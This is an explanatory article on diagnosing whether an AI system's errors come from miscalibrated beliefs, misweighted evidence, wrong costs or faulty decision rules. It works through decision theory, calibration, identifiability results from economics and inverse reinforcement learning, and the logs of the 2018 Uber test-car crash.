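# Attributing AI system errors to miscalibrated beliefs, misweighted evidence or wrong decision rules

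## The steps from evidence to action, and how each can fail

Attributing an AI system's error means finding which step between the evidence and the action went wrong. The system may be a chatbot that gives medical advice, a filter that blocks card payments or the software of a self-driving car. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, splits a decision into a probability that something is true, a judgement of how bad each mistake would be, and a rule that uses both to choose an action.

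Suppose a patient having a heart attack describes chest pain to a medical chatbot, and it advises rest at home. The chatbot may have underestimated the probability of a heart attack because it lacked a medical fact, or because it had the facts but gave the symptom too little weight. It may have estimated the probability correctly but treated a needless hospital trip as just as bad as a missed heart attack. Or it may have judged both the probability and the harms correctly, then given advice that did not follow from them. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, a study prompted by a consumer health product that missed emergencies, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that the remedy depends on the source of the error: a model that cannot recognise an emergency needs better diagnostic ability, and a model with the wrong priorities needs someone to state the right ones.

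### From evidence to belief

A system's belief about a fact it cannot observe is the probability it acts on, or behaves as if it acts on. Researchers often ask a language model to state that probability. The answer is an elicited belief, and it may differ from the probability behind the model's decisions.

Beliefs start from a prior, the probability before the evidence at hand comes in. Say that one in ten people who contact the service has an emergency. The odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false) are then 1 to 9. The patient now reports a symptom that is six times as common among people with an emergency as among everyone else. That six is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. The result is odds of 6 to 9,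 or a posterior probability of 40%. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

For this patient, in natural logarithms, that is −2.20 + 1.79 = −0.41, which is again a probability of 40%. This is the reference probability, the correct one given this evidence, and we can compare the chatbot's belief with it.

*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) calls the last term the "weight of evidence" and sets a condition for it. If a model estimates the likelihood ratio, a value of 6 must occur six times as often among emergencies as among other cases. Otherwise the value is not an accurate measure of the evidence, even if the model combines it with the prior correctly.

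Several pieces of evidence add up in the same way, provided that their errors are independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows how much this condition matters, using artificial cases in which each report is right 65% of the time. A single report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, about 1.9. Three agreeing reports from one source have three times the log likelihood ratio of one report if they err independently, and the same log likelihood ratio as one report if they are copies. If the correlation between the reports' correctness is 0.3, the multiple is 1.70, and if it is 0.6, the multiple is 1.27. A system that treats three copies as independent reports multiplies the odds by 6.4 when it should multiply them by 1.9.

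Misweighting of this kind needs a measure, and the usual one is Bayes' rule with two free weights:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

The economist David Grether proposed this model in 1980 to describe how people err. The weight on the prior is a, and a value below 1 is base-rate neglect, too little regard for how common the condition was to begin with. The evidence weight, b, is how far the evidence moves the belief compared with how far it should. Correct updating has a = b = 1. A linear regression on the log-odds recovers both weights, as *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) explains. *CogBench* (2024) ran that regression on language models, using a task in which the model sees the colour of a ball and judges which of two urns it came from. Its regression also has a constant term, which picks up any lean towards one urn that neither the prior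 nor the ball explains.

The weights can be too high or too low. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) fitted the equation to human subjects' judgements and found weights of 0.681 for the prior and 2.196 for the evidence. Someone using those weights would put the chest-pain patient at about 92%. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), every language model tested changed its beliefs less than Bayes' rule required, though larger models came closer. The cause is unclear, but the paper suggests that the shortfall is related to its test material, in which the evidence was much less probable as text than the claims it bore on. The result therefore doesn't establish that models in general underweight evidence.

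### From belief to action

A belief of 40% does not yet settle what to do. Write p for the probability of an emergency. Sending the patient to hospital is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × false-alarm cost. Keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of p × miss cost. Referral is the cheaper action when

p × miss cost > (1 − p) × false-alarm cost,

and solving for p gives the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting:

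threshold = false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

The threshold depends only on the cost ratio, which is the cost of a missed true case divided by the cost of a false alarm. A ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 1/2, a ratio of 5 gives 1/6 (about 17%), and a ratio of 10 gives 1/11 (about 9%). Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be right to act on the less probable possibility, although this can look like an error from outside. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The threshold can also differ between payments, because the loss from an approved fraud grows with the amount.

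The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer the relative costs of errors from a decision threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but refuse it at any lower risk. He treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Applied to a machine's observed choices, the same inference gives a revealed preference, meaning the costs that best explain those choices. It can recover only the ratio of the costs, because doubling both would not change any decision.

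We can use the threshold to quantify the four faults for the chest-pain patient. The correct cost ratio in the table is 5.

| Fault | Belief | Threshold | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 17% | Go to hospital |
| Wrong probability: prior of 1% in place of 10% | 6% | 17% | Stay at home |
| Misweighted evidence: b = 0.2 | 14% | 17% | Stay at home |
| Wrong costs: ratio of 1 in place of 5 | 40% | 50% | Stay at home |
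| Rule not followed | 40% | 17% | Stay at home |

All four faults lead to the same advice, so the fault can't be identified from the advice alone. The first two both produce a wrong probability, but they are separate faults because the first comes from getting a fact wrong and the second from combining correct facts badly.

The decision rule is the procedure that turns beliefs and the harm of each possible error into an action, and its failures can easily be mistaken for wrong beliefs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) kept the evidence fixed and changed only the harm assigned to each error. A coherent model then changes its action but not its probability, because the harm of missing a heart attack is not evidence that the patient is having one. The fault is in the model's belief if its stated probability shifts with the harm,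 and in the decision rule if the probability holds steady but the action contradicts it.

### Calibration and discrimination

We can check a system's probabilities only over many patients, because any one patient given 40% either has an emergency or does not. Calibration and discrimination are two separate properties to check. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 40 in 100 of the patients given 40% should have emergencies. Discrimination is the ability to rank emergencies above non-emergencies, whatever the exact probabilities. Here are the probabilities of an emergency that three systems give to each of ten invented patients.

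| Patient | Emergency? | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 75% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | Yes | 75% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | Yes | 75% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | No | 75% | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | Yes | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 6 | No | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 7 | Yes | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| 8 | No | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| 9 | No | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | No | 25% | 10% | 50% |

System A is calibrated because three of the four patients it puts at 75% are emergencies, as are one of the two at 50% and one of the four at 25%. System B ranks the patients exactly as A does, but its probabilities are far too low. System C gives every patient 50%, and half of them are emergencies, so it is also calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish emergencies from other cases.

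Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 2, so the threshold for referral is 1/3. System A refers patients 1 to 6, missing one emergency and raising two false alarms, for a total loss of 4. System C refers all ten patients, for a loss of 5. System B refers nobody and misses all five emergencies, for a loss of 10. System C therefore does better than System B, even though C cannot distinguish emergencies from other cases and B ranks patients as well as A does.

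Real risk models show a milder version of this. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease that other researchers had checked on 2 million British patients. Their discrimination was nearly equal (0.771 and 0.776, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking). At the customary threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and NICE Framingham selected 206, because it overestimated risk. Testers who report only how well a model ranks patients would have seen almost no difference between the two. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models for heart surgery, appraisals across medicine have repeatedly found that studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any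 other performance measure.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows only discrimination. It plots the share of true cases caught, on the vertical axis, against the share of non-cases flagged by mistake, on the horizontal axis. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, describe it as all the pairs of these two rates that a model can reach as the threshold varies. At a threshold of 60%, system A catches three of the five emergencies and flags one of the five other patients, which gives the point (20%, 60%). Lowering the threshold to 1/3 moves it to (40%, 80%), and at any threshold below 25% it refers everyone, which gives (100%, 100%). System B has the same curve, because the curve depends only on how patients are ranked. At a threshold of 15%, B refers the same six patients that A refers at 1/3. System C's curve is the straight diagonal that random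 guessing would produce.

The best point on the curve depends on how harmful each kind of error is. According to Rousson and Zumbrunn, the slope at that point equals (1 − π)/π × t/(1 − t), where π is the share of true cases and t is the threshold. With π = 1/2 and t = 1/3, the slope is 0.5. System A's curve has a slope of 3 up to its first point, 1 between the first and second, and 1/3 after that. The best point is therefore the second, where the slope drops from above 0.5 to below it, and it corresponds to the same six referrals.

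To move above the curve, a system has to rank patients better. If system A learned to recognise patient 7's condition and gave that patient a probability of 75%, a threshold of 1/3 would catch all five emergencies with the same two false alarms. The new point, (40%, 100%), lies above the old curve, so the old system could not have reached it at any threshold.

### Where the decomposition came from

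Engineers first met the problem in radar, where an operator has to decide whether a faint echo is an aircraft. An operator who has learned that a missed bomber is worse than a false alarm will report more echoes, catching more aircraft and raising more false alarms without getting better at telling aircraft from noise. Signal detection theory has separate measures for how well an observer tells signal from noise and how much evidence the observer demands before answering yes. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal detectors and Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green applied it to the study of perception. Swets later applied the ROC curve to medical diagnostics.

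The other root is expected utility, the rule that an agent should choose the action whose outcomes have the highest average value when weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set this out in 1944, and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* combined it with personal degrees of belief. Decision analysis brought the idea into artificial intelligence in the 1980s through work on expert systems, which were programs that encoded specialists' knowledge. Eric Horvitz, who helped survey that work in 1988, also co-wrote the 2026 studies of triage and of coherent decision-making.

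### Different faults, different repairs

A system that lacks knowledge needs more training, better information or a further test. Adjusting its threshold only reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other. A system like B, which ranks cases well but states inaccurate probabilities, needs recalibration, a formula that maps each stated probability to the frequency observed for it. Van Calster and colleagues describe the simplest version, which shifts all the risks together until their average matches the observed rate. Someone who cares only about the decisions can move the threshold instead.

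Recalibration that raises or lowers probabilities without changing their order cannot correct a ranking that misweighted evidence has made wrong. Take the chest-pain patient, whose correct probability is 40%, and a second patient with a prior of 30% and no informative symptoms, who should stay at 30%. A system with b = 0.2 puts the first at 14% and the second at 30%, which reverses their order. The weights have to change to fix this. Misweighting sometimes leaves the ranking intact. Elkan's example is the naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that treats every attribute of a case as independent evidence and so counts overlapping attributes more than once. Its probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 but its ranking tends to stay correct, and Elkan recommends finding a new threshold by trial on real data.

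When a system uses the wrong costs, someone needs to state the right ones. Recalibration could also get the chest-pain patient to hospital by inflating 40% to something above 50%, but the chatbot would then tell patients a false probability and would err again as soon as the costs changed. For a model that ignores its own conclusions, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested training on the decision rule. Their training examples pair the model's own belief with the action that the belief and the costs imply, without using the true outcome. This training can make a model's actions consistent with its beliefs, but it can't correct a wrong belief, so a chatbot that mistakenly estimates 6% would still send the patient home even if it followed the rule perfectly.

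Correcting a fault that a system does not have can make its answers worse. Shao and colleagues tested whether telling four models to count each source once, a common remedy for double counting, brought their answers closer to the exact probability. When the reports from a source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044 because they discarded good evidence. GPT-6 Luna's answers matched the instructed rule in only 165 of the 744 cases, yet its error fell by 0.014. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies.

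## Why the same decisions fit several explanations

Several faults can keep the same chest-pain patient at home, and a record of the advice that a system gave to thousands of patients may still not show which fault it has. As before, one caller in ten has an emergency and the cost ratio is 5, so the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the decision threshold is 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5. The chatbot should therefore refer a patient when

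likelihood ratio × 1/9 ≥ 1/5,

which means at a likelihood ratio of 1.8 or more. Suppose that testers try patients with evidence of every strength and find that the chatbot refers only at 9 or more. It keeps everyone between 1.8 and 9 at home, including the patient whose symptom has a likelihood ratio of 6.

### Four faults with one cut-off

Four different faults would each put the cut-off at exactly 9.

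- Equal costs: the chatbot treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Its threshold is then 1/2, or odds of 1 to 1, and the likelihood ratio × 1/9 reaches 1 at a likelihood ratio of 9.
- Low base rate: it believes that only 1 caller in 46 has an emergency, so its prior odds are 1 to 45. The likelihood ratio × 1/45 reaches 1/5 at a likelihood ratio of 9.
- Underweighted evidence: it raises every likelihood ratio to the power 0.27, which is an evidence weight of 0.27. It needs a weakened ratio of 1.8 before it refers, and 9 to the power 0.27 is 1.8. (The exact power is log 1.8 / log 9, or 0.2675.)
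- Ignored costs: it picks whichever label is more probable, "emergency" or "no emergency", and takes no account of the harm of each mistake. An emergency becomes the more probable label at 50%, and the correct probability reaches 50% at a likelihood ratio of 9.

The first fault is in the costs, the next two are in the belief and the last is in the decision rule. All four lead to the same advice for any given patient, so testing the system on more patients would only locate the cut-off more precisely.

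### What further measurements separate

One thing testers can do is ask the chatbot for its probabilities. If it reports the ones it acts on, the four faults predict these answers:

| Fault | No evidence (likelihood ratio 1) | At the cut-off (9) | Strong evidence (81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Low base rate | 2% | 17% | 64% |
| Underweighted evidence | 10% | 17% | 26% |
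| Ignored costs | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If the chatbot reports 50% at the cut-off, that suggests the error comes from the costs or the decision rule, while a report of 17% suggests it comes from the belief. The slope of the reported log odds on the log likelihood ratio then distinguishes the two faulty beliefs. The log likelihood ratio rises by 4.39 from the first column to the last. If the chatbot's base rate is too low, its reported log odds also rise by 4.39, a slope of 1. If it underweights evidence, they rise by only 1.18, a slope of 0.27.

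A faultless chatbot would also report 10%, 50% and 90%, so these probabilities alone would not reveal the fault in a chatbot that treats costs as equal or ignores them. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021), a study of people who learn by watching others, makes the general point that telling a wrong belief from a failure to act well on a correct one requires evidence of both choices and beliefs. The reported beliefs must also be trustworthy, and researchers have tested this in medical diagnosis.

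Testers can also change the costs that they state to the chatbot and see where the cut-off moves.

| Fault | Stated cost ratio 1 | Stated cost ratio 5 | Stated cost ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Costs cut to a fifth | 45 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Low base rate | 45 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Underweighted evidence | about 3,700 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Ignored costs | 9 | 9 | 9 |

"Equal costs" can mean two things here. The chatbot may divide any cost ratio it is given by five, so that 5 becomes 1 and 10 becomes 2. Its cut-off then moves with the stated costs, unlike that of a chatbot that ignores costs. Alternatively, the chatbot may use a ratio of 1 whatever the stated costs are. It then gives the same advice and reports the same probabilities for every input as a chatbot that picks the more probable label, so no test of its answers could tell the two apart. There would be a real difference between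 them only if something inside the system represented the costs.

Changing the costs also identifies the chatbot that underweights evidence, without asking it for any probabilities. But the rows for reduced costs and for a low base rate are identical.

### Why prior odds and costs cannot be separated

This tie holds for every possible test of the decisions. Write O for the prior odds, L for the likelihood ratio and R for the cost ratio. The posterior odds are O × L and the threshold odds are 1/R, so a system refers when

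O × L × R ≥ 1.

The cut-off is 1/(O × R), so it depends only on the product of the prior odds (O) and the cost ratio (R). A cut-off of 9 therefore means the product is 1/9. The prior odds could be 1/9 with a cost ratio of 1, as with equal costs, or 1/45 with a cost ratio of 5, as with the low base rate. Any other pair with the same product would also fit.

Testers could not tell a system with the wrong prior odds from one with the wrong cost ratio in this way, even if they stated a new base rate and a new cost ratio for every case. Suppose one system gets the cost ratio R right but multiplies the prior odds O by a constant factor k. It refers when (k × O) × L × R ≥ 1. Another system gets the prior odds right but multiplies the cost ratio by k, so it refers when O × L × (k × R) ≥ 1. These inequalities are the same, so the two systems agree on every possible case. In the example, k is 1/5.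 A system that multiplied every likelihood ratio L by the same k would agree with both of them.

The argument holds only if the error is proportional. If the chatbot instead believed the base rate was 1 in 46 whatever the testers told it, they could detect the error by raising the stated base rate to 1 in 2. Its cut-off would stay at 9, while the cut-off of a chatbot that shrinks the costs would fall to 1.

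Decisions alone don't determine the evidence weight either. A chatbot with an evidence weight of 0.27 gives exactly the same advice as one that weighs evidence correctly but exaggerates the prior odds and the cost ratio by raising both to the power 3.7. The decisions show only how heavily the evidence counts relative to the other two inputs, so a reported probability is needed to determine whether the evidence or the other inputs are misweighted.

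Economists have known a general version of this result for decades. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives a short proof. Suppose an agent chooses between options whose results depend on the state of the world, and values each option by summing probability × utility over the states. If we replace its probabilities with any others that leave no state impossible, and multiply the utilities in each state by the old probability divided by the new one, every term in the sum stays the same, so the agent makes the same choices.

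If the chatbot's probability of an emergency is cut from 1/10 to 1/46, the harm it assigns to a miss must be multiplied by 4.6 to keep the expected harm the same. The probability of no emergency rises from 9/10 to 45/46, so the harm of a needless referral must be multiplied by 0.92. Since 4.6/0.92 = 5, a miss that was as harmful as a needless referral now counts as five times as harmful. The same decisions therefore fit a chatbot that wrongly treats the two harms as equal and one that weights them correctly but underestimates the base rate of emergencies.

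Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. If money is worth nine times as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, the same indifference implies a 50% chance. Economists usually assume that money is worth the same either way. Leonard Savage, whose theory rests on that assumption, conceded in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along."

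Someone who only wants to predict choices doesn't need to know which of several equivalent pairs of beliefs and utilities is correct, because they all predict the same choices. According to Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, some early theorists thought the problem could be ignored for this reason. But the difference matters to an investor who wants to know what a property expert believes about prices, and to an engineer who has to decide whether to correct the base rate a chatbot assumes or the penalties it assigns to errors.

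Tsakas's remedy is to ask about something in which the agent has no stake. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Researchers offer his wife one bet on the placebo that counts only if he recovers, and another that counts only if he does not. His health is fixed within each bet, so her concern for it can't distort the odds she accepts. Suppose her bets imply that the probability of a placebo is 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he does not. These figures average to the known 50% only if she puts his overall chance of recovery at 20%, since 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5625 × 0.8 = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, she then puts his chance of recovery on the placebo at 0.25 × 0.2/0.5, or 10%. A placebo doesn't affect his chance of recovery, so 10% is also what she believed before the trial came up.

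A doctor's opinion with a known chance of being pure noise can replace the drug trial and is easier to arrange. Testers could ask a chatbot this kind of question. But the method assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, so testers would infer the wrong belief for a chatbot that underweights evidence. Tsakas suggests estimating such updating errors from separate data and correcting for them.

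### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The examples so far have involved only a few possible faults. The problem becomes much worse when an observer allows for any kind of irrationality. This problem came up in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what an agent values from what it does. The methods go back to work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. Researchers hoped that a machine could learn people's goals by watching them.

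*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent with three objects. The policy, π, gives the agent's action in every situation. The reward function, R, gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the agent's rationality, biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function are a possible explanation of the agent if p(R) = π.

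Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs π regardless of the reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. They go on to name three explanations that fit every agent, which they call degenerate:

- The agent values nothing, and its planner produces π anyway.
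- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else, and its planner always takes the largest immediate reward. On this account the chatbot is perfectly rational, and keeping patients at home below a likelihood ratio of 9 is simply what it values.
- The agent gets −1 for whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else, and its planner always takes the smallest reward. It does the worst thing by its own lights every time.

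The chatbot whose planner ignores costs is a mild case of the first, because its advice is compatible with any costs.

Inverse reinforcement learning already had two less serious ambiguities. Behaviour can't fix the scale of the rewards, as with costs, but this is harmless because the scale doesn't affect what the agent prefers. Several reward functions can also make the same policy best in one environment, but observing the agent in enough environments distinguishes them. More observation can't resolve the new ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the agent's action in every situation. The practical consequences are large, too. Whatever policy a helper adopts on the agent's behalf, the evidence can't rule out some reward function under which that policy's shortfall is at least half as large as the worst shortfall possible.

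Most of the paper argues that an observer cannot rule out the degenerate explanations, absurd as they seem, by preferring simpler ones. It measures the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit the agent can generate its policy, by running one on the other, so together they cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate explanation consists of that policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be.

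We can't even determine whether an agent wants something or its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of its decisions. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner reverse it back leaves the decisions unchanged and barely lengthens the program. The explanation that a chatbot aims to help patients and usually succeeds is therefore about as simple as the explanation that it aims to harm them and usually fails.

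Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of a human being is more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, preferring simpler explanations would lead to a wrong one. A true account of a person has to account for the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to say which choices are mistakes, and people disagree about that across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier judgements. The conjecture is supported by informal arguments about people. The true account of a machine may be short, for instance when an engineer has written the costs and the threshold of a payment filter into its code. But the degenerate explanations are close to the minimum complexity for machines as well, so choosing by simplicity would at best produce a tie between them and the true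 one.

None of the ways around this result is very attractive. The result depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol, but they would need to know that explanation already. Penalising programs that take a long time to run does not change the result. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the three degenerate explanations above, but not mixtures of them.

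### Assumptions and experiments that narrow the choice

People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they are likely to make. They call these assumptions normative because no amount of observation could establish them. An observer needs some of them, and the goal is to find a small, safe set.

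An engineer's starting assumption can decide the diagnosis. An engineer who assumes that the chatbot uses the stated costs will conclude from a cut-off of 9 that it has the wrong base rate. One who assumes that it uses the stated base rate will conclude that it has the wrong costs. Both can calculate the exact size of the fault, and the data will never rule out either conclusion. The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, under which an agent picks an action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. This allows for occasional slips but not for systematic errors. An engineer who applied it to a chatbot that underweights evidence, and assumed that the chatbot had the correct probabilities, would interpret its steady refusal to refer patients between 1.8 and 9 as a strong dislike of needless referrals.

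Experiments can replace some of these assumptions, and testers can run experiments on AI systems that they can't run on people. A person who has just judged one patient remembers the case and may try to be consistent with it. But testers can give a chatbot the same case again with one figure changed, in a new context that doesn't include its last answer. They could repeat this to fill in a table of cut-offs like the one above, one cell at a time.

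Researchers can also set a machine's costs themselves when they train it. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, did this with CheXNeXt, a neural network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Training penalises the network for inaccurate scores, and they varied the weight β on the penalty for X-rays that show pneumonia, leaving 1 − β for the rest. If γ is the network's probability of pneumonia, the score with the lowest expected penalty satisfies

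odds of the score = β/(1 − β) × odds of γ.

The network's score looks like a probability, but it is again the product of a belief and the penalty for a miss. Only about 1.3% of the X-rays carry a pneumonia label, and CheXNeXt's designers compensated with a weight β of about 0.99, which multiplies the odds by 99. A patient at the average risk of 1.3% would get a score of 56%. Someone who saw only the score couldn't tell whether the network had assigned pneumonia a high probability or had been trained with a heavy penalty for misses. Caplin and colleagues found that the scores followed the formula closely at every weight they tried. Because they knew β, they could divide out its effect and recover the probability.

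A third advantage is that we can look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house, kings over tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his manner, that he holds the tens. Her beliefs and goals are opposite in the two explanations, but both lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, we could look at the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, and the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%.

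Reading the code shows which explanation is correct only if the variables represent what their names suggest. The signals inside a neural network have no names, so researchers first have to establish what each one represents.

### What it takes to pass a test of rationality

Economists can also test whether any set of beliefs and preferences could make an agent's choices rational. Several of these tests use rational inattention, Christopher Sims's theory in which gathering information takes effort. The agent decides how closely to look by weighing the benefit of better decisions against that effort, then acts as well as it can on what it has learned. A mistake can be rational under this theory, because avoiding it might have taken more effort than it was worth.

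*Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021) applied such a test to 200 neural networks of five designs, which sorted small pictures into ten classes such as cats, trucks and ships. Each test pooled 20 networks of one design that had trained for different lengths of time. A group passed if some set of utilities and learning costs met two conditions. First, no other label could have a higher expected utility than the one a network chose. Second, no network could have done better, net of learning costs, with what another network had learned. Every group passed by what the paper describes as a large margin.

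But the test allows many adjustable numbers. Each network may have its own utility for every combination of true class and chosen label, plus its own learning cost. Twenty networks therefore have 2,020 adjustable numbers to fit error rates that contain only 1,800 independent numbers. The paper notes that a single network always passes, and so does a network that assigns zero utility to every outcome. When the 20 networks had to share one set of utilities, they still passed, but the average margin fell to about a twentieth of its previous size.

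Many different sets of utilities fit the same networks, and the paper chooses the set with the fewest and smallest entries. For a design called VGG16, this set gives recognising a truck a value of 171 and recognising a ship a value of 1.4, so the paper concludes that the network gives trucks about 100 times the priority of ships. In a second group of VGG16 networks, which differed only in how often training halved its step size, the values were 12 for trucks and 146 for ships. It is hard to believe that a change in the step size reversed the networks' priorities, so these numbers are more probably one arbitrary choice among the many that fit. The fitted model did predict how accurate networks would be at new levels of noise in the training pictures, with errors of at most 5.9 percentage points. But those levels lay halfway between levels used to fit the model, so the result modestly supports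 the model and provides very little evidence for the priorities.

Caplin and colleagues' X-ray experiment was a harder test, because the researchers set the penalties in advance and could not adjust them to fit the results. They trained networks with pneumonia weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. If a network picks the best of everything it can learn, networks trained with a given weight should do at least as well under that weight as networks trained with another. But networks trained at 0.7 did slightly better under the 0.99 penalties than those trained at 0.99, with average losses of 0.01365 and 0.01370, even after the researchers corrected the scores for the change of weight. The gap was small but systematic, and the researchers rejected this model of a rational learner (p = 0.001).

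They then tried a looser model, in which some ways of learning carry an extra cost that nobody can observe and that need not correspond to computing time or money. The data no longer contradicted the model. Caplin and colleagues point out that it could still have failed, since any other matching of the three groups of networks to the three weights would have violated it. However, its fit was not secure, because its conditions held exactly in only 53% of the samples when they repeatedly resampled the X-rays.

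## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: faults visible in the logs

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, ran driving software developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. The car made no emergency stop and hit the woman at 39 mph. Going by that behaviour alone, the software may have failed to detect the woman, misjudged where she was going, or recognised the danger and failed to act.

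*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the car's logs to reconstruct what the software computed at each moment. The NTSB investigates transport accidents to find their causes and does not assign legal blame.

### The last 5.6 seconds

ATG's software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted each object's path from the usual goal of that kind of object, such as continuing along its lane, and from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the software had already detected it. Finally, it planned the car's motion around the predicted paths.

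The pedestrian was crossing from the left, and the car was in the right-hand lane. The NTSB gives these entries from the logs:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
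| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The car slowed slightly from 1.5 seconds onwards for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to the pedestrian.

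### Faults in the belief

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every path the system predicted for the pedestrian stayed outside the car's lane. Driving on was correct given those predictions, so the fault up to that point was in the system's belief about the pedestrian's path.

Part of the error came from discarded evidence. Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it treated her as a new object and ignored her tracking history, giving her earlier positions an evidence weight of zero. She had walked from the left-turn lanes into the left through lane and on towards the car, so two positions a second apart would have shown that she was crossing the road. Without the earlier positions, the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

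The other part was the prior. Even when a classification lasted long enough to build up a short history, the software expected a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane. It also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. If a system gives a possibility a prior of zero, no evidence can raise its probability, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. ATG's software was slightly less rigid, since it could predict a crossing from the observed speed of someone it had continually classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

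The logs narrow the problem to the classifier but do not show why it mislabeled the pedestrian. In its account of the data, the NTSB says that the design did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. In its analysis, it adds that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. The first explanation suggests a bad prior and the second suggests poor discrimination between objects. The recorded labels are consistent with both.

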